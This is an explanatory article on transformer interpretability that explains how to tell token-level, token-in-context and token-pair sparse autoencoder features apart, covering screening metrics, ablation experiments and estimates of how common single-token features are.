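# Token-level and token-pair features in transformers: how to tell them apart

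## What a feature is and how tokens come to be combined

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It represents a text as a row of vectors, one for each piece of the text, and updates them layer by layer until it can predict the next piece. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, try to break the vectors down into features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers treat as standing for one thing, such as Arabic script or the word "the" in a mathematical text.

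Some features depend only on which token (a word or piece of a word) is at a given position, while others depend on two tokens that the model has combined. The two kinds can look alike at first, because a feature for a phrase and a feature for the phrase's last word both fire on that last word.

Confusing one kind of feature with another causes practical problems, because researchers use features to monitor a model and to steer it by adding or scaling a feature while the model runs. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a feature that mainly detects the word "wait" can be mistaken for a "reasoning" feature. A monitor that relied on it would miss any reasoning that doesn't use the word, and steering with it might only make the model write "wait" more often.

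### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are usually split into several. A space before a word can also affect whether it is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front of it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without the space. A token's position is its place in the sequence.

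The model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that vocabulary entry, and every layer adds its output to the stream. That output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

A transformer layer has two parts, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) and attention. The MLP applies the same function at every position separately, as in the original transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), so its output at position 7 depends only on the vector at position 7. Attention moves information between positions. In models that predict the next token, a mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones, so information only flows forward.

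### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The obvious candidates for features would be the model's single neurons, but many neurons respond to a jumble. One neuron in a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. To recover the features they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary:

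$$f_m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_m\cdot(x-b_d)+b_m\big),\qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m(x)\,d_m$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector at one position and $M$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder computes $f_m(x)$, the activation of feature $m$, from an encoder vector $w_m$ and a bias $b_m$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, so a negative $b_m$ works as a threshold. The decoder then sums the directions $d_m$, each a vector of length 1, weighted by their features' activations. The encoder subtracts the bias vector $b_d$, and the decoder adds it back. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and $x$ while penalising the sum of the activations, so only a few features are active at a time.

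Bricken and colleagues applied this to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The same equations apply to the residual stream of larger models, though many newer SAEs replace ReLU with a sharper threshold or a rule that keeps only the largest activations.

A transcoder has a similar form but a different target. The version in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce that layer's output through a wider, sparsely active layer. Like the MLP it replaces, it processes each position separately.

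### How attention combines tokens

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the residual stream $x_i$ at the reading position $i$ it computes a query, and from the residual stream $x_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key and a value:

$$q_i=W_Q\,x_i,\qquad k_j=W_K\,x_j,\qquad v_j=W_V\,x_j$$

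It then scores each position, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$. The query and key vectors have length $d$, which is 64 in the original transformer. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are the softmax of the scores, so they are positive and sum to 1. The head adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

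An attention score depends on one pair of positions, but the resulting weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. In an invented example, a head at the hyphen in "COVID-19" gives "COVID" a score of 3 and the hyphen itself a score of 1. Counting only these two tokens, the weights are $e^3/(e^3+e^1)\approx 0.88$ and 0.12, so most of what the head writes at the hyphen comes from "COVID". If an earlier word in the text scores 5, the score for "COVID" is still 3, but its weight drops to about 0.12.

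Only attention moves information between positions in a standard transformer, so a feature at one position can depend on an earlier token only if attention carried information from that token, either directly or through positions in between. Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case of a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Real models show traces of the same constraint. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of the features in GPT-2 Small that respond to a single vocabulary item are in the first of its twelve layers, where attention has had the least chance to mix tokens.

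Two recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, are exceptions because they can also combine tokens without attention. They contain large tables of stored vectors, described in *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). At each position the model takes the current token together with the one, two or (in DeepSeek's case) three tokens before it, looks up vectors for that sequence, and adds them to the residual stream. A gate that depends on the current state scales the vectors up or down. Setting the tables to zero lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 36.8 points on PopQA, a benchmark of questions about little-known entities. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced DeepSeek's version, argues that an ordinary transformer uses several early layers of attention and MLP just to identify a common name that spans several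 tokens. In a model with such tables, a feature can depend on the preceding token even with every attention head switched off, so a test that examines only attention can miss the dependence.

### Skip-trigrams, an early account

Before SAEs came into use, Elhage and colleagues described token combinations in terms of whole tokens. In 2021 they analyzed transformers that had attention layers but no MLPs. With a single layer, such a model amounts to a table of which token follows which, plus a large set of rules they called skip-trigrams. These have the form "A … B C", where the current token B and an A anywhere earlier in the text make C more likely to come next. For example, if the current token is "K" and "Israel" appeared earlier, "nes" becomes more likely, as the next part of "Knesset".

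A head can only handle the three tokens of a skip-trigram in pairs. Its query and key matrices decide how strongly B attends to A, and its value and output matrices decide how A affects the prediction of C once B attends to it. The rule therefore has the form $f(a,b,c)=f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, with no term that links B to C. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their small models. Later work computes a counterpart of $f_1(a,b)$ for features instead of tokens.

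### The kinds of feature

A token-level feature's activation at a position depends only on the token there. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the activation is some function $g(t_i)$. For example, a feature is token-level if it fires on "file" wherever the word occurs, whether in an office memo or a computer manual. Measured features rarely fit this definition exactly, and Cho and colleagues use a looser working definition in which one vocabulary item, along with its inflected and capitalised variants, dominates the feature's activation.

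A token-in-context feature fires on one token, but only in some contexts. Bricken and colleagues drew attention to these features in 2023 and were surprised by how many they found. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. A "the" feature for mathematical prose makes continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. This context is diffuse, since many words can mark a passage as mathematical and no particular one has to be present.

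A token-pair feature is more demanding, since it needs particular content at two positions together. It comes in two forms.

A stored pair feature sits at a single position, after attention has brought in content from another. For example, a feature might fire on "security" only when "social" comes before it. Dictionaries seem to contain many candidates for such features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for features matching 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For about three quarters of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to zero for single neurons. Their check did not establish whether such a feature needs both words or would fire on one of them alone.

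The hyphen in "COVID-19" shows how a feature can come to need both tokens. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that predicts the "19". Suppose that the residual stream at the hyphen contains 1 unit of a "hyphen" direction from the embedding, and that the head from the example above adds 0.88 units of a "COVID came before" direction. Suppose also that an SAE feature has an encoder weight of 1 on each direction and a bias of −1.5. The hyphen after "COVID" then yields $1+0.88-1.5=0.38$. The hyphen in "well-known" yields $1-1.5=-0.5$ and the word "cases" in "COVID cases" yields $0.88-1.5=-0.62$, both of which ReLU turns into zero. Attention only adds the "COVID came before" direction to the residual stream; the bias and ReLU make the feature fire only when both directions are present.

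In this example the threshold is part of the SAE, and the model may never have computed the conjunction. If a neuron in the next MLP layer had the same weights, the model would compute the conjunction too, and could write the result into the residual stream as a separate direction. Bricken and colleagues note that attention alone could in principle make the "COVID-19" prediction, but that the model they studied also uses its MLP layer.

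An attention pair feature belongs to two positions at once. It consists of a direction $d_a$ on the query side and a direction $d_b$ on the key side, and its value is what the two together add to a head's attention score:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\,(W_Q\,d_a)\cdot(W_K\,d_b)$$

Because the activations are multiplied, the value is zero whenever either feature is absent. A token-pair feature has one value for each pair of positions, so a text of 100 tokens gives a triangular grid of 5,050 values, compared with 100 values for an ordinary feature.

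*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" later reaches "Aunt Mary" again, the model predicts "Sue". At the second "Mary", a query-side feature for "Mary" matches a key-side feature for "token after 'Mary'", which is active at "Sue". The match raises the attention score, so the head attends to "Sue", and the value from that position helps predict the same name again. The key-side feature also depends on attention, because an earlier head must first carry information about "Mary" one position forward. Elhage and colleagues had found this two-step mechanism in small models and called the heads that carry out the second step induction heads.

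### Where the kinds run together

These definitions cover different parts of a scale. If the bias in the "COVID-19" example is set to zero, the feature's activation is 1.88 on the hyphen after "COVID", 1 on any other hyphen, and 0.88 on "cases" in "COVID cases". The feature still depends on both tokens, but their contributions add, so either token can activate it alone. Biases between 0 and −1.5 cover the range from plain addition to a strict conjunction.

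The number of features in an SAE's dictionary can also affect whether a researcher finds a single token-level feature or a family of token-in-context features. In small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries for the same model split the "P" feature into many, each for "P" in a different context.

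Attention shows a similar spread. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues expected two populations of features, narrow ones that move one piece of information, as a skip-trigram does, and broad ones that copy a lot. But when they grouped features by the heads that carry them, the group sizes followed a smooth power law. They present this as preliminary. Some of the features they trained to span positions attended only to the current token, so they moved no information between positions.

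Features vary less smoothly in the variety of tokens they fire on. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures this variety by its entropy, which is low if a feature fires on only a few tokens and high if it fires on many. Features cluster at two levels of entropy. Those that recur when researchers retrain the SAE range from single words and groups of close synonyms to concepts with many wordings. Entropy doesn't account for context, so a feature for every "the" and a feature for "the" in mathematics both score low.

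Some features fit none of the definitions well. "Token after 'Mary'" resembles a token-level feature because it depends on only one token, but that token is at the previous position, and in an ordinary transformer only attention can carry information forward from there.

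## Screening for features that follow one token

The quickest way to check whether a feature tracks a single token is to list the tokens on which it fires most strongly and see whether one dominates. This takes no new runs of the model if the SAE's top activations are already online. Cho and colleagues turned this check into a numerical screen and applied it to 3.9 million features from six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features with their top activations and machine-written descriptions. They call a feature that passes the screen a single-token feature.

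The SAEs belong to three families, which differ in training recipe and in the rule that decides which features are active. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models with JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds the feature's own threshold. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and uses TopK, which keeps only the K largest activations at each position. The third family consists of community SAEs for two Gemma models, trained with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of text. Cho and colleagues group the older ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 Small with the Gemma Scope family.

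### Gap ratio and lexical purity

The screen takes the 20 tokens with the highest activations and computes two numbers. The gap ratio measures how far the strongest activation $v_1$ stands above the next one, $v_2$:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{v_1-v_2}{v_1}$$

Lexical purity is the largest share of the 20 places that any one word takes up:

$$\text{purity}=\max_t\frac{|\{i\le 20:\ t_i=t\}|}{20}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token in place $i$, ignoring capitalization and any leading space. Cho and colleagues also count inflected forms as the same word. If a feature's top activation is 10 and the next is 6, its gap ratio is 0.4. If 14 of the 20 places hold forms of "triangle", its purity is 0.7.

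To pass, a feature must have a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a top token that is a complete word, meaning the token starts with a space or the tokenizer's equivalent marker. A "triangle" feature in GPT-2 Small passes easily, with a gap ratio of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91. A "Parks" feature passes more narrowly, with 0.38 and 0.64, and its top tokens include "parking" and "Recreation".

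The complete-word rule removes most of the features that meet the two numerical thresholds. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features meet the thresholds, but only 364 of them also meet the rule. It excludes features for word fragments, although a feature for "alph" can be just as token-level as one for "triangle". The rule is useful for counting features that stand for whole words, but not for deciding whether a particular feature is token-level.

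The formula for the gap ratio doesn't specify whether $v_1$ and $v_2$ must come from different vocabulary entries. If they can come from two occurrences of the same token, a feature that fires equally on every "triangle" scores zero and fails, even though it is token-level. The example features, whose top tokens are variants such as "comment", "comments" and "commented", suggest that $v_2$ belongs to a different entry. But purity is hard to satisfy with 20 different entries, because few words have 12 variants. A workable version computes the gap between different vocabulary entries and the purity over individual occurrences.

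Cho and colleagues defend their thresholds as conservative, partly by comparison with a null model in which chance alone divides the activation among 20 tokens, following a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution for random shares that sum to 1). The 99th percentile of the gap ratio under this null is 0.77, and they point out that their threshold of 0.3 lies well below it. But a conservative threshold would lie above it. Suppose that every way of dividing the activation among the 20 tokens is equally likely. The probability that the gap ratio reaches $g$ is then

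$$P(\text{gap}\ge g)=\prod_{j=2}^{20}\frac{j}{j+s},\qquad s=\frac{g}{1-g}$$

For $g=0.3$ this gives 0.35, so about a third of random draws would pass. None of the eight example features in the study has a gap above 0.51, so none would exceed the 0.77 threshold. The screen has to rely on purity to rule out chance instead, which works fairly well because one word would hardly ever fill 12 of the 20 places if the tokens were random.

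Whether a borderline feature passes can also depend on the data. In the original export, 364 features in GPT-2 Small passed on their top 20 tokens. In a newer export from Neuronpedia, with the same thresholds, 219 passed on their top 5 tokens and 164 on their top 10. Ma and colleagues use a different measure, the share of a feature's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. That share exceeded one half for 30% to 78% of the features they examined, depending on the model, layer and text.

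### Comparing a feature's direction with token embeddings

The second detector needs only the weights of the model and the SAE. It compares a feature's decoder direction $d_m$ with the embedding $E_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\cos(d_m,E_t)=\frac{d_m\cdot E_t}{\|d_m\|\,\|E_t\|}$$

The token with the highest cosine becomes the feature's presumed target, and the gap ratio compares the two highest cosines instead of the two highest activations. A feature passes if its gap is in the top 1% for its layer and its highest cosine exceeds 0.2. Whitespace and special tokens don't count as targets, and there is no purity criterion. Cho and colleagues introduced this detector because they found almost nothing in LlamaScope with the activation screen. They attribute this to the conversion of those SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU after training.

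Because the cutoff is relative, the detector cannot select more than 1% of a layer's features. When Cho and colleagues tried it on eight types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of the features in six of them. They took this as a sign that the activation rule makes little difference there, but the cutoff alone would produce similar figures. For a single feature, the cosine is more informative than whether the feature passed the cutoff.

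The cosine is also easier to interpret in early layers. Later layers add more to the residual stream, and single-token features align less closely with embeddings as depth increases. So a low cosine in a late layer is only weak evidence that a feature is not token-level.

### Checking the screen against other evidence

For 64% of the single-token features in GPT-2 Small, the description on Neuronpedia contains the feature's top token, compared with 8% of other features. The descriptions are only a partly independent check on the screen, because both draw on much the same examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which a language model writes the description after reading texts that activate the feature.

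The decoder directions are better evidence because the activation screen doesn't use them. Single-token features point in more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.103 between two of them, compared with 0.022 for other features. Both averages are close to zero, so this difference between the groups can't be used to classify an individual feature.

Comparing a feature with its own top token is more useful. The average cosine between the feature's decoder direction and that token's embedding is 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for others. Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to find the next token whose logit it raises most. This was the feature's own top token for 89% of single-token features and 12% of others. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output, so the two checks overlap heavily.

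The layer 0 SAE for GPT-2 Small contains 331 of the model's 364 single-token features. According to its configuration page, Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, it reads the residual stream before the first transformer block. At that point each position holds only its token's embedding and a position vector, so none of the SAE's 24,576 features can depend on another token. Apart from any effect of position, they are all token-level by definition, yet only 1.35% pass the screen. The others include features for word fragments and for groups of tokens. Failing the screen is therefore no evidence that a feature depends on context.

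This also complicates comparisons between models. Lieberum and colleagues read the residual stream after each block, so layer 0 of GemmaScope corresponds to layer 1 of the GPT-2 SAEs, where the screen found only 17 features. Single-token features in Gemma-2-2B appear to be spread over many layers, with about 3% in layer 0. But Cho and colleagues counted them with the decoder detector, whose cutoff within each layer tends to even out the counts across layers.

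### Purity and the firing rate

Purity describes how often the token is present when the feature fires strongly. It gives no information about the reverse, which is how often the feature fires when the token is present. Bricken and colleagues checked both for the features they studied in detail, under the names specificity and sensitivity. For a feature and a token $t$, with $N$ counting positions in a large sample of text, the two rates are

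$$\text{specificity}=\frac{N(\text{active and }t)}{N(\text{active})},\qquad \text{firing rate}=\frac{N(\text{active and }t)}{N(t)}$$

As an invented example, take a text sample with 50,000 occurrences of "the" and two features that respond to it:

| | Feature for "the" | Feature for "the" in mathematical prose |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "the" | 49,500 | 2,000 |
| Active on other tokens | 2,600 | 105 |
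| "the" among the top 20 activations | 19 | 19 |
| Purity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Firing rate | 99% | 4% |

Both features pass the purity threshold with the same score, and both can have a large gap between "the" and the next token. Only the firing rate distinguishes the feature that is close to token-level from the token-in-context feature.

The decoder detector can also mistake a feature for "the" in mathematics for a feature for "the" in general, because both may point towards the embedding of "the". Cho and colleagues checked the 2,872 LlamaScope features that this detector selected and found that each fired on its presumed token at least once in about 524,000 tokens of text. A feature that fires on only 4% of the occurrences of a common word would easily pass that check.

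One of their own examples may be a stored pair feature that passed as a single-token one. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the decoder detector selected a BatchTopK feature for the token "al". Neuronpedia describes this feature as "et al. citation abbreviation". If it needs "et" before "al", it is a pair feature. Counting how often it fires on "al" in other settings, such as Arabic names, would be a first step towards finding out.

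A feature can also look more specific in its top activations than it is overall. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature fired strongly, 81% of all the tokens on which it fired, and 25% of those on which it was barely active. A top-20 list includes only the strongest activations, so it helps to compute both rates over all activations and again within bands of strength.

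Even features that look easy to interpret can have low firing rates. Tian and colleagues showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and tested whether the feature fired on them. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries.

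A low firing rate on a token can have several causes. The feature may fire only in a particular kind of text or when a particular word appears earlier, or another feature may fire in its place on some occurrences. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-" and that a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. A low rate on varied text shows that the feature's activation depends on more than the token, but not what else it depends on.

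The sample has to be varied, because the second feature in the table might fire on nearly every "the" in a collection of mathematics papers. Even a high rate isn't enough to show that a feature depends on the token alone. A feature could fire on every occurrence of "security" but four times as strongly after "social", and only comparing its activations across occurrences would reveal that.

### Removing a single-token feature

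Cho and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution $f_m(x)\,d_m$ from the residual stream, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's own token (the model's score for that token as the next one, before softmax). For comparison, they removed five other features of similar activation strength from the same SAE and measured the same logit at the same positions.

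The decoder detector selected the single-token features for this experiment, which covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of those layers, removing the selected features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls.

| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Features whose token keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
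| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 95.5% |

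Most of these effects are consistent but tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent, while the median change for Llama-3.1-8B lowers them by 31%. At the position of "triangle", the logit for "triangle" is the model's score for the same word coming next, so a drop shows that the feature was pushing the model to repeat the word. It doesn't show whether later layers rely on the feature to recognize the word.

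Geometry might explain the drop, since any vector that points towards a token's embedding might raise that token's logit. To test this, Cho and colleagues compared single-token features with the most closely aligned other features they could find. Single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested, although the match was often poor because few other features were as well aligned. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was 1.91 for single-token features and 1.32 for the aligned controls, so alignment probably explains a good part of the effect there.

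The effect changes with depth in the Gemma models. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop grows from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter. Removing an early feature mostly disrupts the layers that follow, while removing a late one changes the output directly. Cho and colleagues report that the total disruption to later layers is 4 to 16 times higher for early features. Part of that difference arises because early features have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has about three. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow the same pattern. Its largest average drop, 1.83, is in layer 1, and by layer 30 the drop is only 0.11.

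### The SAE family as a variable

The last column of the table shows what Cho and colleagues call recovery. They ranked all tokens with the logit lens at the layer where they removed the feature, and counted a token as recovered if its rank number no more than doubled. This happened for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, compared with 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features in the two Gemma 2 models and 91% in Gemma-3-1B. Removing features also disturbed at least one later layer for 92% or more of the starting layers under GemmaScope and BatchTopK, compared with about a third under LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are locally redundant, meaning that other features at the same layer carry the same information.

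The logit changes make this conclusion doubtful for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest recovery but also by far the largest median logit drop. A token that ranks first by a wide margin can lose much of its score and still stay near the top. The LlamaScope results also come only from Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on it, so both the language model and the SAE differ in the comparison with GemmaScope.

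Comparisons within one model are more convincing. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of BatchTopK and GemmaScope features that had the same target token in the same layer of the same model. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token's rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature, though recovery was about the same. For "al" at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the logit by 2.72, while removing the GemmaScope feature lowered it by 0.38. By one measure of their effect on later layers, the two features matched in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, such as "operatorname", and in 29% of pairs for function words.

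The activation rule doesn't explain these differences by itself. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covered 3.5 million features, had linked the choice between JumpReLU and TopK to a 46-fold difference in how common single-token features are. Cho and colleagues compared the two rules directly, using SAEs of the same size on layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. This time JumpReLU features had the larger effect, pushing their tokens down by 311 places, compared with 200 for TopK. Two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes also gave clearly different results. An ablation result therefore applies only to the SAE that produced the feature, and researchers who switch SAEs need to rerun the test, even on the same model.

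### What a feature responds to and what it does

A feature with a clear trigger may not have a consistent effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the changes across the whole vocabulary, whereas Cho and colleagues followed one token's logit. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which are tied to stable information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying, regardless of which word is copied.

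In Gemma-2-2B, Hoang and colleagues selected 239 pointer-like candidates that were active on at least 90% of the examples in a task such as copying or translation. In one SAE, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on a task of matching words to labels from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94%. Yet only three of the 239 candidates shifted the output in one consistent direction. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and another 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for. The lack of a consistent direction is consistent with copying, since a copying feature has to raise the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

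Value-like features had more structured effects, but each feature's effects usually spanned several directions. In the TopK SAE, only 14 of the 1,167 value-like features with enough data had a single consistent direction. Anyone steering a model with a single-token feature therefore has to test its effect in several contexts, even if its purity and firing rate are high.

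## How common single-token features are, and how training changes that

Published estimates of how many SAE features follow a single token range from about 1% to more than three quarters of a dictionary. Most of this spread comes from differences in what the studies counted, since two of them used the same SAEs. Cho and colleagues found one single-token feature among the 24,576 features in the layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 Small. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that 76% of the features in that layer fire on at least one token when the input is only that token after a start-of-text marker.

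### Comparing the published figures

| Source | What a feature must do to count | Features examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | One whole word dominates its top 20 activations | GPT-2 Small, all layers | 1.48% |
| Cho and colleagues | The same, with word fragments allowed | GPT-2 Small, all layers | 17.2% |
| Dooms and Wilhelm | It reconstructs common single tokens | GPT-2 Small | 35–45% |
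| Dooms and Wilhelm | Some token fires it without any context | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 76% |
| Ma and colleagues | A few of its top tokens activate it when inserted into other text | Candidate "reasoning" features in several models | 45–90% |

The 1.48% is misleading because Cho and colleagues counted 364 features across all twelve layers but divided by the 24,576 features in one layer. Dividing by all 294,912 features gives 0.12%, and the same correction reduces the 17.2% to 1.4%. Layer 0 contains most of the 364 features, so neither 1.48% nor 0.12% describes a typical layer.

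The 76% figure uses a much weaker criterion, which is that some token can fire the feature on its own. A feature for units of length would count because "feet" alone can fire it, even though "meters" also does. The "COVID-19" feature with its bias set to zero would count too, because any hyphen fires it, though it fires more strongly after "COVID". Dooms and Wilhelm also used each feature's responses to isolated tokens to predict which tokens would activate it. The top prediction was right for 39% of the features that responded, or about 30% of the dictionary.

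The remaining 24% can't be used to estimate the number of pair features, because descriptions of this group differ. The paper *Tokenized SAEs* describes it as the features that no single token activates. A longer post on the same work, with the same title, describes it as the features that respond to no short n-gram (a run of n successive tokens). A strict feature for "social security" would therefore belong to the 24% under the paper's description and to the 76% under the post's.

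Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that almost 70% of features reconstruct common bigrams, or two-token sequences. We can't infer from this how many features are single-token, because a feature for "security" helps to reconstruct "social security" whether or not it depends on "social".

Ma and colleagues found the 45–90% range among only the 100 features in each configuration that best separated reasoning text from other text. They also inserted several tokens at once, so a feature can meet the criterion without being specific to any one of them.

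The share of single-token features also depends on dictionary size. Cho and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Small it rises from 0.8% to 1.48%, or from about 25 features to 364, as the dictionary grows from 4 to 32 times the width of the residual stream. They also report that the share falls with model size, to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. But the choice of detector makes more difference than model size. In Gemma-2-2B, 0.47% of one layer's features is only 77, while their decoder detector finds 2,626 in the same model.

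A reasonable starting assumption about a middle-layer feature is that some token will activate it on its own, but that no single word accounts for all its activity.

### Why dictionaries drift towards tokens

An SAE's training loss is an average over positions. In a model that reads from left to right, identical text up to a position always produces the same activation there, so the average can be grouped by context:

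$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_c p(c)\,\ell(x_c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of training positions with context $c$, and $\ell(x_c)$ is the reconstruction error and sparsity penalty for the activation $x_c$. Common contexts therefore get more weight in the loss, and these are short. Dooms and Wilhelm trained on sequences of 256 tokens. With 300 million tokens, there would be about 1.2 million sequences, so a word that makes up 4% of the text would appear as the first token about 47,000 times, with an identical activation each time. A particular 50-token context will rarely occur twice.

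Exact repeats are only part of the explanation, because first tokens make up just 0.4% of the training data. Activations later in a text also contribute, because they still resemble the activations that their last few tokens produce alone. Dooms and Wilhelm compared activations in 38,000 prompts with those of single tokens read alone, and the prompt's final token was often nearly the closest match. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full prompt's activation adequately at every layer. A frequent word therefore produces a dense cluster of similar activations, and a feature that covers the cluster greatly reduces the loss.

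Reconstruction error is also lower for more frequent tokens, as this account predicts. This evidence is correlational, and a direct test would train SAEs on text with token frequencies evened out. Ma and colleagues also support this account by proving that a sparsity penalty can favour recurring cues over more varied content.

SAEs also reconstruct each position separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probability. If $z_t$ is the list of feature activations at position $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty, with weight $\lambda$, minimising the loss amounts to assuming

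$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\prod_{t=1}^{T}e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

The training objective for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has no term that links one position to another, so it does not reward keeping a feature active across a passage. Yet Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. When they separated activations into slowly and rapidly changing parts, the SAE codes were more similar to the rapid part (0.54) than to the slow part (0.35 to 0.37). In a story, SAE codes for the word "and" clustered together regardless of what was happening.

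An SAE can still learn a stored pair feature under this assumption, because attention may already have combined the two tokens in the activation the SAE takes as input. The bias is towards frequent, local patterns, which can include common phrases.

### Tokenized SAEs

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE the token's contribution for free. They add a table with one learned vector $\ell_t$ for every vocabulary entry $t$, and the decoder adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction:

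$$\hat{x}=b_d+\sum_m f_m(x)\,d_m+\ell_t$$

Each $\ell_t$ starts as half the activation the model produces when it reads that token alone, and training then adjusts it. The features only need to supply what the table leaves out. The encoder is unchanged and receives the full activation, so a feature can still depend on the token.

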